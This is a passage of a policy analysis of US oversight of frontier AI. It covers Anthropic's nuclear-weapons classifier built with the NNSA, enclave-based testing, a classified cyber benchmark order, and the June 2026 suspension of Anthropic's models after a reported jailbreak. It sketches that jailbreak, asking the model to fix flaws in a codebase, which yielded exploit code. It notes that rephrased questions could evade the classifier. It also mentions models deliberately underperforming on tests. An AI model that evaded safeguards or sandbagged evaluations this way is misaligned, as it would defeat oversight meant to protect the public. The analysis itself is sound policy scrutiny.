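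To see what such a rate would mean in practice, suppose Claude's users hold a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The number is illustrative, since Anthropic says such conversations are rare and does not publish a count.

| Harmless prompts tested without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Most false alarms to expect in a million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
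| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the same traffic also included 100 conversations about building a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. At the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for 80 prompts, it would also raise 37,500 false alarms, so about one flag in 400 would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in 12 would be correct. The true rate may be far below the bound, and Anthropic's review of grouped conversations should remove many of the mistakes. But the published test cannot show whether the classifier would wrongly flag very few conversations or tens of thousands.

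The bound also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic reports that they did not, because the synthetic data contained clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations often fell into grey areas. Anthropic took the absence of false positives in the test to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Its experience with the Middle East news suggests more caution, at least for discussions of policy and current events. A count of flags in real use, with the share found harmless after review, would be more informative than the synthetic test and would reveal nothing about weapons.

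The detection rate is better supported, because the test contained more weapons prompts. With 11 or 12 misses in about 220, the true miss rate for prompts of that kind is probably between 3% and 9%. But a determined user could rephrase a question. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of evading detection, at least one of 20 would succeed about two times in three. That user would also set off the classifier about 19 times, so the company would have a good chance of noticing them even if it missed the crucial question. This makes the classifier more useful for finding suspicious users than for blocking every dangerous answer.

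A harder problem is that the NNSA supplied both the list of indicators from which Anthropic built the classifier and the examples from which it generated the test prompts. If the NNSA had overlooked a route to a weapon, that route would probably be missing from both, and the omission would not lower the score. The partners also refined the classifier over several rounds. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones already used to guide the improvements, which would overstate how well the classifier works on new prompts.

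The NNSA's confirmation has some value, since a company cannot grade this kind of test by itself. But the agency was a partner in the project and was partly checking its own work. Anthropic's account mentions no reviewer outside the partnership. It also omits what a year of red teaming found about Claude, which is arguably the more important result. Disclosing whether Claude gave testers meaningful help beyond public sources would be of little use to attackers. Users whom the classifier wrongly flags may never find out, and the account describes no way for them to object.

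### Was nuclear knowledge the right thing to guard?

Several writers have questioned the premise behind such a safeguard, although none was writing about the classifier itself. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda points out that Manhattan Project scientists already knew the bomb had no essential secret, because other countries could work out the physics. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore focused on plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count.

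*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, comes to a similar view. It reports on 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts and concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining nuclear material. It suggests that testing the physical and digital defences of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing what models know. The experts worried more that a model could piece together public documents to find a weak point in a plant, plan an attack on it or help deceive its staff. Many conversations with a model about such plans would never mention weapon design, so a classifier for weapons development might miss them.

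These arguments make the classifier less important, but I would not say they make it pointless.

A group that had stolen nuclear material would still need a weapon design, and its questions to a chatbot might be the first visible sign of the plot. Running a classifier also costs much less than guarding a plant.

Secrecy may have skewed the research. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which ran the workshops with the Frontier Model Forum, observes in *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) that the AI community has paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. It suggests that people may assume they need deep nuclear expertise and classified access to make progress. The Frontier Model Forum says developers without realistic information about threats struggle to design tests or decide what score should count as dangerous. It wants shared tests that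 use no classified information. Far more people could scrutinize such tests, but the tests could not cover the most sensitive steps in building a weapon.

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to AI companies handling sensitive nuclear data, for example when their models help to write licence applications for reactors. It argues that a model trained on such data may reveal it to attackers, and that the companies lack the expertise to manage nuclear secrets. The NNSA's method avoids most of these problems because Anthropic received a list of indicators and some example prompts, but no weapon designs. A smaller leak remains possible, since someone who could see which questions set off the classifier might learn which lines of enquiry the government takes seriously. This risk grows as more companies adopt the approach, which Anthropic offered to share through the Frontier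 Model Forum.

### A private model and a secret test in sealed hardware

The NNSA could test Claude directly only because Anthropic let the model run in a government environment. A company might refuse to do that with its most valuable weights, and an agency will not send its secret questions to the company. CSET says recent privacy-enhancing technologies allow outsiders to examine AI systems without compromising security or intellectual property. One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

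A test in such an enclave would start with a small program that the company and the agency have both inspected. The program loads the model, asks it the questions, marks the answers and reports a score. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program inside it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. The company and the agency each check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, and only then send the keys that unlock the encrypted weights and questions.

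The test then runs inside the enclave, which releases only the agreed result, perhaps a single score, and erases everything else. The result carries a signature that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. The company never sees the questions, the agency never holds the weights, and neither can secretly change the score afterwards. A legislator or a judge could later confirm that the score came from this model and this test without seeing either. Nobody outside the partnership can do that with the figures that Anthropic published.

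Anthropic's account of its work with the NNSA describes no hardware of this kind, and nuclear secrets would be a demanding first use for it. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer, because its keys are used to verify the whole arrangement. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, especially with physical access to the machine, which whoever houses it would have. A spy who broke into this machine might obtain both a frontier model and a set of questions about nuclear weapons. An agency would be reluctant to put Restricted Data on it unless the agency controlled the building, in which case the company would have to trust the agency's guards again.

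The result can leak information too. One score reveals very little, but a company that could run the test a thousand times, changing the model slightly each time, might work out what the questions were about, so the partners would have to limit the number of runs. They would also lose some of the value of human testers, because an expert can follow up a half-correct answer and notice an unexpected danger, while an automatic marker checks only for what its authors anticipated.

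An attestation also cannot show that the test was sound. If the answer key is wrong or the questions are too easy, the enclave will still sign the misleading score. It cannot detect a model deliberately doing badly. The fingerprint covers only what the company loaded, so a score for Claude's weights alone would not apply to Claude running with a nuclear classifier. People with security clearances, independent of both the company and the agency that wrote the test, would still have to read the questions and judge whether a pass is meaningful.

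## The classified US test for frontier models

The nuclear tests concerned one subject and one company's models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability. This test has wider consequences, because a model's result helps determine whether the government sees the model before other outsiders do, and who else may use it early. The director of the NSA, which itself hacks foreign computers to gather intelligence, has the final say over the test.

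### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that may use it before wider release.

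Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, which the preceding passage discusses, or also to deciding whether a particular model crosses it, a job for which the order names nobody else. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director does both, which is probably the right reading. The federation objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

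The NSA may also want to use the models it tests. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but leaves the details to the framework. CISA, a civilian agency, might have been a counterweight to the NSA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

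The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They could therefore show results to outside experts, but they have no duty to do so.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section. The government can still use other powers, such as export controls, which it applied to Anthropic the same month. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that felt forced into a review would have to sue under some other law.

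### When the 30 days begin

Under the order, the government receives a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many accounts instead describe the window as up to 30 days before public release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) described access to models "before they're released". The Congressional Research Service described the window correctly in its summary, but later in the same paper referred to the time "before public release".

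Suppose a developer plans to release a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before those companies get the model and 91 days before the public does.

The review comes before a period of restricted access, so it is a mistake to read it as a last check before launch. The order sets no limit on how long that period may last. During it, some organisations can use a powerful hacking model to find and repair their own weaknesses while others have to wait. The choice of partners may therefore matter more than the length of the review. The word "other" also implies that the government is one trusted partner among several, which fits the clause on licensing better than the idea that developers need the government's approval does.

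Even on the correct reading, the order leaves much open. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week. The order does not specify what happens if a developer's plans change or if the reviewers have not finished in time. De Mooy points to the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took place while officials were still writing the framework. It showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. The finished framework may settle these points, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

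### A framework that is neither classified nor public

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. The next day White House staff went over the final version with a selected group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

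The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order indeed does not require publication, but by withholding the framework without classifying it, the White House avoided having to identify any harm from disclosure, as classification would have required. In early November, the White House was still withholding key documents despite a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

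Most public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Sources told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that it does not clearly define the last two criteria. Various officials conduct the review, rather than a single agency. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

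If the leaks are accurate, the framework differs from the order in two important ways. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's "national security risks" could include biological weapons or almost anything else. The order also makes no exception for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. Either officials changed the scope of the policy or the sources described it loosely.

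The leaked security rules are just as hard to interpret. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. This is sensible because the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The framework would also limit employees' access during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would restrict how companies use unreleased models internally, which few safety policies do. If it means government employees, it is an ordinary precaution. The government could clarify this in one published sentence without helping an attacker.

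| Part of the process | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The full text |
| Benchmark and threshold | Nothing, because both are classified |
| Voluntary framework | Leaks, although it is unclassified |
| Models reviewed and their results | No official list |
| Trusted partners | No list and no selection criteria |

De Mooy calls the list of roughly 100 approved organisations the least examined part of the process and potentially the most consequential. The order's stated purpose for early access is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help. Without a public list or criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether such organisations are among the 100 or whether large technology companies took most of the places. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government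 would qualify.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before the order, CAISI was probably the best public source on what government testers were finding, but it was already becoming less open. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department removed the details from its website later that month.

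On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which did not explain why the reports had to stop.

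Concern about misuse justifies withholding some findings, but not stopping every report. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone, including foreign intelligence services, can download those models, so a report on them reveals no American company's secrets. It could still expose the government's test methods, but CAISI could leave those out. The halt most hurts businesses deciding whether such a model is safe to install.

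CAISI had no firm duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Officials could therefore end the practice of publishing with an instruction, without changing a law or persuading a court.

The pause has lasted much longer than the 60 days the agencies had to design the framework. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found in November that the centre had still not resumed publication. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

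### Who supervises CAISSI

In the same report, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an article in The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they agree that the White House is taking closer control.

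A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which is plausible given how many agencies the order involves. Some people think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. It needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has called for more funding for it.

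Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, though none of the reports shows that this has happened. But Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly stopped the centre's publications, and the NSA's director must consult him when setting the threshold. Three of the centre's senior staff would also now report to his office. If a CAISSI test contradicted the NSA's, the disagreement might never become known outside the White House.

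CAISI is also badly placed to resist pressure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out its responsibilities. The administration fired one director days after hiring them in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no public reason, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run it since. An informal reporting line also makes oversight harder, because it may leave no document for Congress to ask about.

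AI policy has also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August for civilian oversight of frontier AI, and she is sponsoring a bill to establish it. Her reason, she told Nolan's readers, was that the public can see and question what officials do at a civilian agency.

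### Does the framework favour large companies?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) argues similarly that secret thresholds and a government preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Both criticisms appeared within days of the framework's completion, and neither could point to a release the framework had blocked. Unlike a licensing regime, the arrangement legally allows developers to refuse to take part. But De Mooy suspects that laboratories cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off, and a company that sells to the government or fears an export order may not feel free to refuse.

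The evidence that large companies have an advantage is stronger. Three of the biggest laboratories commented on the draft, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the later briefings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the rules. The administration had said in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three, but a start-up outside those talks still cannot read the rules.

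The effect of excluding open models on competition is less clear. Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models because they appear to have government approval, but also the opposite view, that developers trying to catch up will face fewer obstacles. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, predicts a boost for Chinese open-source companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replies in the same article that a voluntary review was never the right tool for dealing with Chinese models. Hoefer is right, since a laboratory in Beijing is unlikely to volunteer, but that does not explain why an American developer of open models should be unable to ask for a review.

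The administration could make a better case for secrecy than it has. Companies may share more if they trust officials to be discreet, and a description of where the government stores unreleased models would interest spies. These reasons would justify removing some passages from the framework, but not withholding the definition of a covered model.

### Federally funded centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government agencies under long-term agreements. It suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers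 whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

Such a centre could catch technical errors without exposing the test. The federation accepts that this would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. Those resources would limit the expense more than the delay, as a second assessment of every model could use up much of the 30 days. A centre could save time by examining the benchmark before any model arrives, then rechecking only results close to the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

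The assessors' independence from the NSA is a bigger problem. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. The federation sees the assessors' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to report that a Pentagon agency wrote a bad test. It would help if each assessment went to an inspector general or a congressional committee at the same time as it went to the NSA. The government could also tell the public whether the assessor agreed with the result, without revealing any of the questions.

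### Published criteria for partners

The federation proposes that NIST write and publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, based on what an organisation does. The criteria might include whether an organisation runs essential services or maintains widely used software, and whether it can keep the model secure. They would disclose nothing about the benchmark, but a rejected hospital or software firm could at least see which requirement it had failed.

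Publishing the partners' names is riskier, because attackers could use a list of 100 organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose where to steal that access. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April. Officials could publish the number of partners in each sector immediately and the names once the model is on general sale, when early access is no longer worth stealing.

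Criteria alone would not prevent favouritism. If 1,000 organisations meet the standard and there is room for 100, officials and developers still have to choose, and the word "collaborate" in the order leaves unclear whether officials or developers are responsible for the choice. They would need to publish how they choose among qualified applicants and how many they turn away. Breaking the figures down by size of organisation would also show whether the rural hospitals and community banks were getting in.

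### Annual statistics and a right of appeal

De Mooy proposes, at a minimum, a yearly unclassified report on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with a summary for Congress and prompt public notice of any restriction. The yearly figures would be safe to publish. With only a few models a year, readers might guess which one had a long review, but that would embarrass a company more than it would help an attacker.

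The value of these figures depends on consistent categories. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal power. If time ran out, the developer could release the model. Without such a list, officials could describe a six-week delay as a conversation and leave it out of the count. Even with the list, if every model passed, only someone who had seen the test could tell whether the models were safe or the test was too easy.

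De Mooy proposes that officials who fail to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that after repeated failures the whole programme should need renewal by the legislature. This is more useful than a promise to publish alone, because CAISI's reports stopped without any such consequence.

De Mooy wants a developer that believes its result is wrong to get a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to a different government authority. Statistics would not help such a developer. The NSA could explain the result to company staff with security clearances even when it could not publish its reasons. But no developer would appeal against a mistaken pass, so an outside assessor would need the power to challenge one.

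### A public threshold with secret tests behind it

De Mooy would follow the precedent of export controls on encryption. Developers would use a public screen to see which models to submit, and the classified benchmark would determine which of those are covered.

The obvious candidate for a screen is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

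A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computation about every eight months, a developer could train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The model would be just as capable but fall far below the threshold. Officials would have to halve the threshold every eight months to keep covering the same models. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking while adding little to the total computation used.

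The comparison with encryption therefore holds only in part. An exporter could read a key's length from the product's specification, but somebody has to test a finished model to find out how well it can hack. De Mooy would add published categories of dangerous capability to the figure for computation. One category might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers could check for that with their own tests, and the NSA could keep its test questions secret.

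The final decision rests on the classified benchmark, so it is acceptable for the screen to catch too many models. Testing a harmless model takes some of the testers' time, but a dangerous model that stays below the screen's threshold might get no government test at all. This supports setting a low threshold and letting the NSA request a model below it if the agency records its reasons.

While testing is voluntary, developers have little reason to design models that stay just under a published threshold, because they can decline the review. They would have much more reason if Congress made testing compulsory, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. For now, a public threshold would mainly make refusals visible, provided developers also disclosed which of their models crossed it. Customers could then ask why a company had not submitted one. The same threshold could apply to models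 with published weights, which the leaked framework leaves out even though nobody can recall them after release.

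## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after President Trump signed the order for voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The model on general sale stayed off for nineteen days, while selected US organisations got the other back slightly sooner.

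Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, with filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the suspension.

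### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown, so its warning is harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

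Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter. It barred Anthropic from giving the models to any "foreign person" without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The department declined to comment.

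The next day, the White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. A dated record of the calls would settle much of this dispute without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

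### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". The company described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

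Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement should have mentioned this, because working exploit code is closer to an attack than a list of bugs is. But Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

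If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from foreign hackers. However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, and a more ambitious attacker might have got further with the same technique. Anthropic says its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". It says the technique got only requests in this margin past the filters and unlocked none of the model's special hacking ability. Sacks took a much graver view, and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Outsiders would need to see tests of the technique on harder targets to know who was right.

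Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than it justified, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose her and supplied the report, so her review was not neutral, but she was an expert from outside the dispute.

Semafor also reported a more serious allegation, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was well founded, it greatly strengthens the case for acting within hours. But intelligence agencies often cannot publish the evidence for such a claim, so an unnamed official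 could easily exaggerate it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts may be compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. CAISI could have clarified this, but officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its reports.

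### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place and noted, without elaborating, Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

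The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. Anthropic did not say whether Lutnick had made any of it a condition of lifting the controls.

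### How export law reached a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers software and technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule probably applies to a foreign engineer who handles Anthropic's model weights. It is much less clear whether it applies to a foreign customer, who only sends a prompt and gets an answer.

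In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers, and all use of it. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. An answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. That argument would cover only certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

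Control over any use of the model has the least support. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests House members thought BIS lacked it.

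The government could reply that access gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished program code even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

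Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made that authority look weaker, because Lutnick had relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but had applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that there were public grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

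### A private letter and a limited right to sue

Export controls usually come from published rules that bind everyone, but Commerce can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce can therefore issue them very quickly. Because the letters are private, competitors cannot read the standard they might have to meet, and the public may never hear of a letter unless somebody reveals it.

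A company that objects to a federal decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge then decides whether the agency followed proper procedure and had adequate reasons. But *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts most export-control decisions from that act's provisions on public rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. A court could reject both arguments, however, without considering whether the jailbreak was serious. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and recommended its repeal. Congress nevertheless included an exemption in the 2018 export-control law. Some more recent proposals would require officials to get court approval before blocking a model.

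Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It is a small company in San Jose with employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the judge may never have to decide the question. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated, which is understandable because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a quick settlement mattered more to it than a legal precedent.

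### Customers and defenders

Legion, a litigant, said that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot, though the model had been on sale for only three days. Other businesses had also built Fable 5 into their products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to also look for indirect connections, since a sales tool or an automated agent might be sending requests to a restricted model without its users knowing. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers had lost a tool they were using. Several French politicians took the episode as proof that Europe should not depend on models that Washington can switch off.

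Defenders of computer networks had a particular reason to object, because they use the same abilities as attackers to find flaws before someone exploits them. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. It had nearly 150 signatures two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". This is an overstatement, since other American models remained available for such work. But the order did take Mythos 5 away from partners Anthropic had selected for defensive work, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

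### OpenAI's turn

The effect on other companies was visible within two weeks. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. The two accounts therefore differ on the government's role in choosing the partners.

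Commerce cleared the general release after CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that OpenAI openly criticised the wait. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and no law required it. But Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that complies with a request under that threat has no formal order to challenge in court.

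### The case for acting within hours

The government's case for the suspension is stronger than its explanations were. In April, Anthropic had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Two months later it put a model of the same class on general sale, relying on filters to keep it safe. A trusted company then reported a way around them. Officials could not publish the method without giving it to attackers, and they could not wait weeks for certainty while anyone with an account could try it. They could also reverse a suspension, unlike an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

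This justifies a pause of a few days, but it does not explain why the order was aimed at foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies. A proportionate remedy might have been to make Anthropic send every security-related request to an older model until the company repaired the filter. Fable 5 already did this with the requests it blocked.

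### What officials could have disclosed

| When | What officials could have published | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 June | The letter, the type of threat, and who could lift the order | Anthropic's statement and Sacks's post |
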